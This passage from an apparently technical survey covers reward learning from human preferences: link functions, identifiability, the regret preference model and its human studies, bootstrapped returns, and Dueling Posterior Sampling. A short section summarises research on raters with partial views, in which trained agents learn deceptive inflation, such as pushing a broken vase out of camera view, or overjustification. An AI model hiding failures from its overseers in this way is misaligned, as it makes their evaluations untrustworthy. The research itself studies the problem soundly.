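In both columns the first two differences add up to the third, so the answers fit both links equally well. The bend is necessary because a straight line with slope 1 would predict a probability of 1 in the last row, and the learner could rule that line out.

Now let action a lead to outcome 1 with probability 0.61 and to outcome 3 with probability 0.39. Compared with b, it is worth

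$$0.61\times0.847-0.39\times1.386\approx-0.024$$

under the logistic link, and

$$0.61\times0.2-0.39\times0.3=+0.005$$

under the bent one. The best action is therefore b in the first case and a in the second. (Wang and colleagues print the two probabilities the other way round, which would make b better under both links.)

Under the logistic link, action a is better when outcome 1 has a probability above 0.621. Under the bent link the threshold is 0.600, so the two links imply different choices only when the probability is between these values. The ambiguity also depends on having so few outcomes, because each additional outcome gives the learner more sums of utility differences to check. If the utilities filled a whole interval, two increasing links could both fit every comparison only if their implied utilities were the same up to shifting and rescaling, because the differences would have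 to add up along every possible chain of outcomes.

Zhang and Ying's batch comparisons don't require a known link, but in this example the batches would have to be large. With the utilities of the bent link, action a's expected return is 0.005 higher than b's, and it takes about 2,400 episodes for the typical random error in a's average return to shrink to that size.

### Constants, episode length and discounting

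Suppose the learner adds a constant $c$ to the reward of every step. Every segment of $n$ steps then gains $nc$, so the difference in reward between any two of them stays the same, and so do people's answers. If every episode has the same length, the shift is harmless because it raises the value of every policy equally. For reward models with several parameters, Liu and colleagues state that comparisons identify only the parameter directions that affect differences in reward. When all episodes have 20 steps, for example, the weight on "number of steps" does not affect these differences.

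Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy if the agent can end an episode early. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 2 to each reward makes it +1, and the best policy then avoids the goal for as long as possible. Yet people who compare segments of equal length give the same answers in both cases, whether or not they make errors.

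Knox and colleagues observed this problem in grid worlds. With both synthetic and human preferences, learning with the partial-return model failed catastrophically unless they added a stopgap remedy. They suspect the problem partly explains why researchers so often give every task a fixed length. A designer can do this by letting a finished episode continue in a final state, so that an added constant also rewards the agent for waiting there.

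Comparing segments of different lengths also exposes the shift. At a reward of −1 per step, a person prefers a six-step route to an eight-step one, but at +1 the preference reverses. This explains an apparent conflict between two papers. Skalse and colleagues prove that logistic comparisons of segments determine the reward of every possible step exactly, including any constant added to all steps. Their theorem allows segments of any length, including a single step against an empty segment, whereas Knox and colleagues assume equal lengths.

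Comparisons of short segments can also fail to reveal the *discount factor* γ. In discounted problems, a reward received $t$ steps later counts $\gamma^t$ times as much. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 after two steps. The later reward is worth 1.62 if γ is 0.9, but only 0.5 if γ is 0.5. People who compare single steps confirm only that 2 is better than 1, so the designer has to supply γ. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known language-model applications use segments of length one. Not knowing γ does no harm there if the episode really is a single step.

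### Winning more often and earning more

Since the better policy can lose most of its comparisons, a learner that records only which policy won may pick the wrong one. Suppose one policy returns 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, while another always returns 1. The first has an expected return of 2, twice that of the second. Under the logistic link at temperature 1, however, it wins with probability

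$$0.2\,\sigma(9)+0.8\,\sigma(-1)\approx0.415.$$

If the link is known, a learner can avoid this mistake by also recording which outcomes people compared. People prefer the outcome worth 1 to the one worth 0 in 73.1 per cent of their answers, and the outcome worth 10 to the one worth 1 in 99.99 per cent. The log-odds are 1 and 9, so the three utilities are 0, 1 and 10, up to an additive constant. From these and the known chance of success, the learner can calculate that the risky policy is worth 2. It can therefore identify the better policy even though that policy loses most of the comparisons. Algorithms that treat policies as the arms of a dueling bandit ignore which outcomes people compared, so they need a policy-level assumption like the one Xu and colleagues make.

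Without such an assumption, counting wins may not produce a ranking, as in the earlier cycle of policies with returns of (2, 4, 9), (1, 6, 8) and (3, 5, 7). The cycle remains when judgements contain errors that follow the logistic link at temperature 1. Each policy still beats the next, and the third beats the first, with win rates of 50.3, 53.0 and 53.0 per cent.

The cycle is harmless, since the three policies are equally good. The one that Xu and colleagues use in their proof has unequal values.

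| Policy | Returns | Expected return | Beats, without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 | R in 52% of comparisons |
| Q | always 0.02 | 0.02 | P in 80% of comparisons |
| R | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | Q in 60% of comparisons |

The best policy, R, loses narrowly to P, and the worst policy, Q, beats P by a wide margin. No policy is a Condorcet winner. A von Neumann winner always exists, but it need not have the highest expected return.

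### What stays undetermined

Skalse and colleagues work out, for several kinds of data, which changes to a reward function would be undetectable even with unlimited data. They consider episodes that never end, with a known discount factor and rewards that may depend on the current state, the action and the next state.

The most important of these changes is *potential shaping*. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the potential is 3 on the rug and 0 elsewhere. The robot gains 3 whenever it drives onto the rug and loses 3 whenever it leaves, so a trip from the door to the dock has the same return as before.

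*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that, in general, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. A trajectory of $T$ steps therefore gains $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$ in total. In an endless discounted episode with bounded potentials, the first term vanishes. The second depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't control, so the optimal policies stay the same whatever the transition probabilities. In that setting, a constant shift is also a form of potential shaping, according to *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), so it doesn't change the optimal policies either.

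The following table gives the results of Skalse and colleagues. For the logistic link, it assumes a known temperature.

| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that remain invisible | Enough to find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns of full trajectories | Shaping with zero potential at every start; rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Logistic comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every start; rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
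| Logistic comparisons of segments of any length | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Comparisons of gambles by expected return | Shaping with equal potential at every start; positive rescaling; rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of full trajectories | At least those in the row above, and sometimes more | Not always |

The first two rows are nearly the same. A learner that receives unlimited logistic comparisons can recover the return of every trajectory up to a single constant, and adding that constant to every return doesn't change any answer. With finite data, the recovered returns also contain estimation errors.

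For problems with a single step, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) removes the remaining additive constant by fixing the reward of one reference action. In language-model training, people compare responses to the same prompt, so the reward model could add a different constant for each prompt without changing which response is best. Scores for different prompts are therefore not comparable.

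### Recovering the reward or only the policy

A learner might aim to recover the reward function, the ranking of all policies, or just an optimal policy. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, positive rescaling and *redistribution*, which moves reward between an action's possible next states but keeps the action's expected reward the same. Many more changes preserve the optimal policies, such as lowering the reward of an already suboptimal action by any amount. Skalse and Abate prefer to require the same ranking of all policies because algorithms often cannot find an optimal policy in complex environments, and the reward function then has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

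Knowing only the best policy also helps little when the environment changes. Suppose a learner knows that the risky action is best at even odds, and the chance of winning then falls to 45 per cent. The learner cannot tell whether the risky action is still best unless it has also recovered the payoffs, +11 and −10. With those, it can calculate that the risky action is now worth −0.55 and switch to the safe one.

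Redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected value causes a similar problem. Payoffs of 11 and −10, 1 and 0, or 101 and −100 all average 0.5 at even odds. If the first payoff in each pair has a 45 per cent chance instead, the averages become −0.55, 0.45 and −9.55. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the transition probabilities change, redistribution alone can give an action any expected reward in the new environment. This affects learning from demonstrations, because a demonstrator who chooses by expected reward acts the same way under all three pairs at even odds. Logistic comparisons of trajectories avoid the problem because the person judges the outcome that actually occurred. However, they provide no information about steps that were unreachable during training, such as those in a room behind a locked door.

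When several reward functions remain possible, the performance lost by picking the wrong one varies greatly. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* calls the set of equally plausible rewards the *feasible set* and offers a way to quantify this loss. In the safe-or-risky problem, if the reward for winning could be anything from 0 to 20, either action could be worse than the other by as much as 5. In the example with the two links, choosing the wrong action loses at most 0.024.

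Identifying separate objectives is harder than identifying a single utility. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies comparisons in which people can prefer one of two trajectories, call them equal, or call them incomparable. In its model, people rate each trajectory on several objectives, such as speed and safety, and their answer depends on the differences between the two trajectories' ratings. A larger total difference makes a clear preference more likely, and differences that vary more across objectives make "incomparable" more likely.

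Unlimited answers to sufficiently varied comparisons identify the total utility. With two objectives, they also identify each objective, except for which is which and the scale of the conflict between them. Speed and safety can't be told apart, for example, because a trajectory that is 3 better on speed and 1 worse on safety gets the same answers as one that is 1 worse on speed and 3 better on safety. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers. Differences of (2, −1, −1) and (1, 1, −2) have the same total and the same spread, and the learner could rotate the ratings of all trajectories in this way without changing any answer.

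The same policies maximise the total utility under all these changes. Drago and colleagues also prove that, with two objectives, any policy optimal for some weighting of the learned objectives is optimal for some weighting of the true ones, as long as the learner doesn't underestimate how sensitive people are to conflict. With three or more objectives, this exact guarantee covers only weightings that are close to equal.

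## Do people choose as the models assume?

The usual model assumes that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, apart from random errors. Knox and colleagues tested this on people in 2022 and found that a model that also accounts for where a segment starts and ends predicted their answers better. Researchers have since studied what goes wrong when a learner assumes the wrong model, and whether people can learn to answer as a model assumes.

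### The regret preference model

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. One two-step segment takes it two squares closer to the goal, and another two squares further away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would choose the segment that approaches the goal.

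Their alternative starts from the *optimal advantage* of an action,

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s).$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under an optimal policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and acts optimally afterwards. The advantage is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. Adding up these losses along a segment $\xi$ gives its *segment regret*, and the regret preference model applies the logistic link to the difference:

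$$R(\xi)=-\sum_{t}A^*(s_t,a_t),\qquad P(\xi_1\succ\xi_2)=\sigma\bigl(R(\xi_2)-R(\xi_1)\bigr).$$

Segment regret measures the quality of the decisions in one segment, whereas the regret in a regret bound is the total the agent loses over the course of learning.

In the example, a step away from the goal loses 1 point and makes the remaining route one step longer, so it lowers the best attainable return by 2. The segment that leads away from the goal has a segment regret of 4, and the one that approaches it has a segment regret of 0. At temperature 1, the regret preference model predicts that people choose the segment that approaches the goal 98 per cent of the time.

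Without randomness in the transitions, segment regret has a simpler form:

$$R(\xi)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\bigl[\text{partial return}+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\bigr].$$

The model therefore uses the values of the start and end states as well as the partial return. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape has lowered the return so far, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer the clip in which the car is about to crash.

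The two models agree when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The choice between them therefore doesn't affect guarantees about whole trajectories in such environments. It does matter for shorter segments, and for whole trajectories when transitions are random.

### Identifiability and its price

The regret preference model is provably identifiable. Segment regret is never negative, and it is zero only if every action in the segment is optimal. With unlimited answers, the learner can rank all segments of a given length by regret, and those at the top contain exactly the optimal actions. A policy that takes only these actions is optimal. Any reward function that fits all the answers produces the same ranking, so it has the same optimal policies.

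This argument needs no particular link function. It only requires that people choose the segment with less regret more than half the time, and choose at random when the regrets are equal, so it also covers a judge who never errs. Adding a constant to every reward now changes people's answers if it changes which actions are optimal.

In return, the model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues concede that this is less plausible when people have less expertise, and compare it to the common assumption that human demonstrations are close to optimal. The assumption is demanding, because somebody who could reliably tell optimal actions from all others would already know the best policy, and many designers want a learner because nobody knows that policy.

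The model also assumes that people ignore luck. In the earlier example, people choose between a safe outcome of 0 and a gamble with equal chances of +11 and −10. The gamble is optimal, so the model predicts that people prefer gambling and losing 10 to playing safe, and that they are indifferent between winning and losing the gamble. Knox and colleagues think that people can judge either decisions or results, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

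Even then, error-free answers identify the optimal policies only for the environment in which people gave them. People would give the same answers if the win were worth 100 instead of 11, so we cannot tell from them whether the gamble would still be right at worse odds.

### The delivery study

To test the two models on people, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a delivery van moves one square at a time on a 10 × 10 grid. The episode ends when the van reaches its destination, which earns 50 points, or hits a sheep, which loses 50. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. Bad behaviour is easy to spot, but the best move is hard to work out from most squares. Knox and colleagues designed the game this way so that it would violate the regret preference model's assumption to some degree.

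The subjects were people in the United States recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and were paid 5 dollars each. In the instructions, points were described as dollars, and the subjects' goal was to maximise the van's financial outcome. They drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, and then for two episodes on the real map. They then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. For each pair, they could choose the left or right segment, answer "same", or answer "can't tell". The "can't tell" answers were left out of the analysis.

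The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 subjects for a low score on a test of the rules, and another 35 because they had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs. The results therefore describe the third of the subjects who understood the game best. Because the researchers taught everyone the rewards, the study tests how people apply a known utility, not whether they have such a utility for behaviour that matters to them.

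The next table shows how well each model predicted answers not used to fit it. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual answer, so lower is better. The last column converts the loss into an approximate probability per answer.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 0.54 |
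| Regret preference model | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Partial return and state values, with fitted weights | 0.548 | 0.58 |

The regret preference model predicts people's choices better than partial return does, but both are much closer to chance than to certainty. This is partly because neither model allows for the answer "same" and partly because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. Some methods assume that people answer completely at random in a fixed share of cases, but adding this assumption improved none of the models.

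The fitted weights in the last row, scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1, are 0.94 for the end state's value and −0.53 for the start state's value. The regret preference model requires 1 and −1, and the partial-return model requires 0 for both. These subjects thus cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about what it had earned on the way, but they made only about half the allowance for its starting position that the regret preference model requires.

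Better prediction also led to somewhat better policies. Knox and colleagues fitted a reward function to the answers under each model, computed the best policy for that reward function, and scored the policy with the true rewards, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 1. With about 180 or more answers, both models always produced a near-optimal policy, defined as one scoring above 0.9. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret preference model did so more often than the other model.

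This comparison favors partial return more than it appears to, because the researchers collected some of the data specifically to help it. Those segments end before the third step, which makes it possible to detect a constant added to every reward. Without them, the policy from the partial-return model scored −12.7, while the one from the regret model scored 0.999.

Learning with the regret preference model takes more computation. A segment's regret depends on the optimal policy for the reward function being considered, so in principle the learner has to solve the planning problem again whenever its reward estimate changes. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing 70 policies in advance and using whichever was best under the current estimate in place of the optimal policy. Their reward function had only six features, and they expect choosing the prepared policies to be harder in complex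 tasks.

Wrongly assuming the regret preference model may also be riskier than wrongly assuming the partial return model. In 100 randomly generated delivery maps with simulated choosers, learning worked better when it assumed partial return but the choosers followed regret than when it assumed regret but they followed partial return.

### When the learner mistakes advantage for reward

Many systems work well while assuming partial return, which is puzzling if people's choices follow the regret preference model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The standard method fits a number to each step so that the sums along segments, passed through the logistic link, match people's answers, and it treats this number as the reward. But if people judge by segment regret, the number that matches their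 answers is the optimal advantage.

If the estimate is perfect, the mistake does no harm. The highest advantage in every state is zero, so no policy can collect more than zero in total, and a policy collects exactly zero by always taking optimal actions. So the best policies for the advantage are also the best for the true reward, and they stay the same whatever discount factor the designer picks. In effect, the learner has applied potential shaping, with each state's optimal value as its potential.

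The shaping also speeds up learning. Under the true reward, the robot in the example loses 1 point for every move, so it learns only later which moves led to the goal. The advantage is 0 for a step closer and −2 for a step away, so the robot gets immediate feedback on each move. In simulations with 100,000 error-free comparisons, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, reached good policies faster with the learned advantage than with the true reward.

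An imperfect estimate can fail badly because the answers don't determine the overall level of the learned numbers. Suppose the numbers are all 1.5 too high, so that a step closer to the goal earns +1.5 and a step back earns −0.5. A robot trying to maximize its total then gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and it never finishes. If it instead picked the action with the highest number in each state, it would still go straight to the goal, since adding the same constant to every number doesn't change which is highest.

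The deciding factor in Knox and colleagues' simulations was the highest total reward an agent could collect on a loop, a route that returns to its starting state. The agent avoids ending the episode if this total is positive and seeks to end it if the total is negative. The researchers ran 1,080 experiments in small grid worlds to compare using the learned numbers as a reward with simply choosing the action with the highest number. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which did better in 73 of them.

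Including segments that continue after the episode has ended, with a reward of zero, partly corrects the level of the learned numbers. It is more direct to treat the numbers as advantages and skip the planning stage, but advantages don't carry over to other environments as a reward function may.

The same reasoning offers another way to interpret how language models are trained. Developers commonly train a chatbot to choose the response with the highest learned score, as if the conversation ended there. The program would be the same whether that score is a reward or an advantage. If it is a reward, this training ignores the response's effect on later turns, but an advantage already includes that effect, so choosing the highest score is correct.

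All these simulations generated their answers from the regret preference model, so they show what would happen if people followed it exactly. In the main comparisons, the learner could also store a separate number for every state and action. A reward function built from a few features, such as "brick" or "coin", often cannot represent the advantage, because the advantage of a move depends on the destination's location. Using such a reward function to learn the advantage would therefore often violate the realizability condition that many of the guarantees require.

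### Teaching people to fit the model

Designers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports five such experiments, most of them with the delivery game. In each, a control group saw the segments without help, while the other groups received information, training or a question meant to make their answers fit one particular model more closely.

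In one experiment, the screen displayed each segment's partial return or segment regret next to the animation. In another, subjects learned to calculate one of these quantities, practised on 12 pairs with feedback and then judged new pairs without help. In a third, subjects received the same training but gave their answers in a different game, with a spaceship and different rewards. The mildest change was to the wording of the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

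The table shows how often subjects' answers agreed with an error-free version of the target model.

| What changed | Target model | Subjects (changed / control) | Agreement, control | Agreement, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed numbers | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
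| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training in another game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training in another game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Wording of the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In every row, the control group, which had no special help, agreed more with the regret preference model than with partial return. This supports the 2022 result, and the three smaller experiments did so with people from a different recruitment service, Prolific. Because the control groups already leaned towards the regret preference model, there was less room to move people towards it.

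Displaying the numbers had a large effect, but doing so requires the true reward function, which nobody has in a real application. Training is more practical, but its effect transferred to the spaceship game for partial return but not for the regret preference model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the reason. Subjects who had learned to calculate segment regret found it harder to concentrate and rated their skill at 4.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.0 for partial return.

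Wording had a smaller effect, and for the regret preference model it was not significant. A fifth experiment added tunnels that move the van to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad result. Neither new question in this experiment moved people significantly towards the model it was meant to favour. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", instead moved people towards the regret preference model.

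The smaller effects come from groups of 9 or 10 people. The statistical tests treat each of a subject's roughly 50 answers as a separate observation, so a few unusual subjects could strongly influence the results. The resulting policies mostly improved, but when subjects were trained in partial return within the same game, the learned rewards led to near-optimal policies less often than those from the control group. The researchers attribute this to the partial-return model's problems with identifiability.

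Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer the objection that such methods change people's preferences themselves. They argue that the methods leave a person's reward function alone and change only how the person turns it into an answer. Their experiments give this some support. All subjects had learned the same rewards and passed a test on them. If the extra training had only taught people the rewards better, their answers should have fitted both models better, but each group's answers moved mainly towards the model it had been taught.

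The subjects' opinions complicate this defence. After the training experiment, the researchers asked how often subjects agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 for "always disagreed" to 7 for "always agreed". The mean was 6.3 for the regret preference model but 4.2 for partial return. Subjects trained in partial return thus often reported the segment with the higher score so far without thinking it was better, so their answers measured partial return rather than their preferences.

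Whether this is a problem depends on the person's utility. If it is a sum of rewards for individual steps, the learner needs an accurate report of that sum, whether or not the person likes the segment. But the owner from the earlier example cares only whether the robot crosses the rug, not how often. Teaching this owner to add up steps would produce consistent answers that misstate what the owner wants. The better fit would then hide the model's error, because answers from people who have learned a model no longer test it. This cannot happen in the delivery game, because the researchers chose an additive utility.

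### Guesses about the future

The regret preference model assumes that people know the environment well enough to tell which actions are optimal. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop this assumption. In their model, people judge a segment by its *bootstrapped return*,

$$\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{\text{end}}),$$

where $V$ is the person's own guess about the rewards still to come. The guess may be wrong.

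For example, a robot stands on square 2 of a nine-square corridor and has to reach a treasure on square 9. Each step gives a reward of −1. Segment A takes the robot one step left to square 1, and segment B takes it two steps right to square 4. The partial returns are −1 and −2. A person who knows that the corridor has walls expects 8 more steps after A and 5 more after B, for totals of −9 and −7, and prefers B. Another person wrongly believes that the corridor wraps around, so that a step left from square 1 leads to square 9. This person expects 1 more step after A and 4 more after B, for totals of −2 and −6, and prefers A.

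Although both people want the same thing, a learner that accounts for the walls and assumes the regret preference model would infer from the second person's answers that something valuable lies at the left end. If the learner instead assumes that people compare bootstrapped returns, it estimates the reward and the guess separately, and can attribute the preference for A to a mistaken belief. It can separate the two because segments that end in the same state share the same guess. The guess cancels out when those segments are compared, so only the rewards affect the answer.

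Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two conditions. First, some reward function must express the person's preferences between complete, endless futures, including gambles over them. Second, the person must prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it, and must imagine the future the same way for every segment. Then any reward function that, combined with some guess function, reproduces the person's preferences between segments also expresses their preferences between complete futures. The proof also requires that, in the imagined future, the starting state has no effect on how often each state occurs in the long run. This requirement is a poor fit for settings where a robot can have an accident it never recovers from.

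A learner that assumes people choose by bootstrapped return can still recover the right reward if they in fact choose by partial return, because it can set all guesses about later reward to zero. It can also do so if people choose by regret, as long as their beliefs about the environment are correct. But a learner that assumes partial return or regret will not generally recover the right reward from people who choose by bootstrapped return.

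Separating beliefs from goals takes a lot of data. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two choosers on a 5 × 5 grid, one of whom wrongly believed that the grid wraps around. The learner recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons of short segments to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. These simulations left out pairs that end in the same state. Using only such pairs made learning faster, especially when the guesses were large compared with the rewards.

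Marklund and Van Roy did not test the model on people. The delivery study offers some indirect evidence, since its subjects gave the end state nearly the full weight that bootstrapped return requires. They also gave some weight to the start state, which bootstrapped return ignores, so their answers fell about halfway between bootstrapped return and the regret preference model. The calculation used the true optimal values, not the subjects' own guesses, so it cannot show whether mistaken beliefs explain some of the answers that no model predicted.

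### Raters who see only part of what happened

People can also be wrong about the past. A person who judges a robot from a camera above the dock doesn't see what it did behind the sofa. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only part of what happened. Each rater forms a belief about which trajectory took place and chooses, with logistic errors, according to that belief.

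Training on such answers rewards the appearance of good behaviour. Lang and colleagues define two resulting faults. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent makes its performance look better than it is, for example by pushing a broken vase out of view. In *overjustification*, it makes an extra effort to look good, for example by taking a longer route so that the camera records how carefully it drives. They prove that, under certain conditions, training is guaranteed to produce a policy with at least one of these faults. This requires no intention to deceive, because the agent is simply trained to do what the raters' answers reward.

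A learner that accounts for what the raters could see can sometimes do better. In some cases the answers then determine the return up to an additive constant, as they would with full observation. In other realistic cases, some ambiguity remains however many answers the learner collects. Suppose a rater sees the robot arrive at the dock and thinks it equally likely that it did or did not hit the sofa on the way. Utilities of 10 for a clean run and 4 for a collision average 7, and so do utilities of 8 and 6. The rater's answers about this view would be the same with either pair of utilities, so they don't determine how much effort the robot should spend avoiding the sofa.

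## The first two algorithms with guarantees: posterior sampling and policy search by duels

The field's first theorems covered two algorithms that have little in common. Dueling Posterior Sampling, by Novoseller and colleagues, estimates a hidden reward for every state-action pair and plans with these estimates. It came with a regret bound, which Novoseller later weakened considerably. Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search, by Xu and colleagues, never estimates a reward. It works backwards from the end of the episode, using duels between actions to find the better one in each state. Xu and colleagues bounded the number of comparisons it needs to find an ε-optimal policy.

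### One round of Dueling Posterior Sampling

The algorithm maintains two probability distributions, one over the transition probabilities and one over the rewards. Each round has five steps:

1. Draw one set of transition probabilities and one set of rewards from the distributions.
2. Compute the best policy for this imagined environment by value iteration, which works backwards from the last time step and picks the action with the highest reward plus expected future value.
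3. Draw again and compute a second policy in the same way.
4. Run each policy for one episode and ask the person which trajectory is better.
5. Update both distributions.

The transition probabilities are the easier part to learn, because the robot sees where each move takes it. The algorithm counts the outcomes and uses a Dirichlet distribution, which turns counts into a distribution over probabilities. Suppose the robot has tried to move east on one square of the rug 10 times and slipped twice. If the algorithm starts with one imaginary observation of each outcome, its estimate of the slip probability is 3/12, or 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.12. After 1,000 tries and 200 slips, the estimate is 0.201 and the standard deviation is 0.013.

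Drawing a model at random, instead of using the best estimate, makes the robot explore. While the distributions are wide, the two draws often differ and lead to different policies. As the distributions narrow, the draws become more alike, and both policies approach the best one. This random drawing is called posterior sampling or Thompson sampling, and dates from 1933. Novoseller and colleagues borrowed the second draw, which lets the learner compete with itself, from a dueling-bandit algorithm called Self-Sparring.

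### Credit assignment by regression

The rewards are harder, because one bit has to inform the estimates for every state and action in two trajectories. The algorithm describes each trajectory by its visit counts and subtracts one list from the other. In round $i$, let $\mathbf x_i=\mathbf x_{i2}-\mathbf x_{i1}$ be the difference, and let the label $y_i$ be $+\tfrac12$ if the person prefers the second trajectory and $-\tfrac12$ otherwise. With utilities scaled so that the linear link has slope 1, the expected label is exactly $\mathbf r^\top\mathbf x_i$. Estimating the rewards is then a linear regression of labels on count differences. At the start of round $n$, the estimate is

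$$\hat{\mathbf r}_n=M_n^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}y_i\mathbf x_i,\qquad M_n=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\mathbf x_i\mathbf x_i^\top .$$

This is *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty of $\lambda\|\mathbf r\|^2$ to the squared errors. The penalty pulls the estimates towards zero and gives a unique answer even when there are fewer comparisons than rewards.

Take a toy version of the robot's task with just three pairs of state and action: driving along the edge, crossing the rug and waiting at the dock. In the first comparison, the second trajectory contains one more move along the edge and one fewer across the rug, so the count difference is $(1,-1,0)$. The person prefers it, so the label is $+\tfrac12$. With λ = 1,

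$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&0\\-1&2&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^{-1}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&2&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $M^{-1}$ by $\tfrac12(1,-1,0)$ gives the estimate $(\tfrac16,-\tfrac16,0)$. The estimate rises for the edge, falls by the same amount for the rug, and stays at zero for waiting because both trajectories contained the same amount of waiting.

In the next comparison, the second trajectory has one more move along the edge and one fewer step of waiting, and this time the person prefers the first. The count difference is $(1,0,-1)$, the label is $-\tfrac12$, and the new estimate is $(0,-\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. The algorithm now ranks waiting at the dock above crossing the rug, although the person has never compared the two directly.

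A single answer often leaves it unclear which feature was responsible for the preference. If the first comparison had instead had the difference $(2,-1,-1)$, the estimate would have been $(\tfrac17,-\tfrac1{14},-\tfrac1{14})$. The regression penalizes the rug and the waiting equally because the answer doesn't distinguish their effects. Later comparisons in which the two counts vary separately will correct this, if the robot produces such trajectories.

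The algorithm draws its rewards from a normal distribution around the estimate,

$$\tilde{\mathbf r}\sim\mathcal N\bigl(\hat{\mathbf r}_n,\ \beta_n(\delta)^2M_n^{-1}\bigr),$$

$$\beta_n(\delta)=R\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(M_n)^{1/2}\lambda^{-d/2}}{\delta}}+\sqrt\lambda\,S_r .$$

Here $d$ is the number of state-action pairs, $R$ (at most 1) bounds the noise in the labels, and $S_r$ is a known upper bound on the length of the true reward vector. The matrix $M_n^{-1}$ represents the uncertainty that remains after the comparisons. The difference between the rewards for edge and rug has a variance of 2 before any answer and 2/3 after the first, while the variance of their sum stays at 2. The factor β widens the distribution so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true rewards stay inside an ellipsoid of matching size around the estimate in every round.

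This widening is large. With δ = 0.05 and $R=S_r=1$, β is about 3.7 after the first answer in the example. The estimated difference between edge and rug is 1/3, but the draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 3, so the rug still looks better than the edge in 46 per cent of draws. After 100 answers to that same comparison, 75 of them favouring the edge, the rug still looks better in 28 per cent of draws.

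Both trajectories have the same number of steps, so the entries of $\mathbf x_i$ always add up to zero, and we cannot learn the average level of the rewards from the comparisons. In their proof, Novoseller and colleagues ignore this average and all other combinations of rewards that don't affect the best policy.

### Regret on two trajectories, information from one difference

Proofs for linear bandits, where a learner picks a feature vector $\mathbf x_i$ and observes a noisy payoff $\mathbf r^\top\mathbf x_i$, look at first as if they should carry over. Their central step bounds the sum

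$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf x_i^\top\Bigl(\lambda I+\sum_{s<i}\mathbf x_s\mathbf x_s^\top\Bigr)^{-1}\mathbf x_i .$$

Each term measures how uncertain the learner still is about the option it has just chosen. Every choice adds its own vector to the matrix, so the learner cannot stay uncertain about an option it chooses often, and the sum grows only logarithmically.

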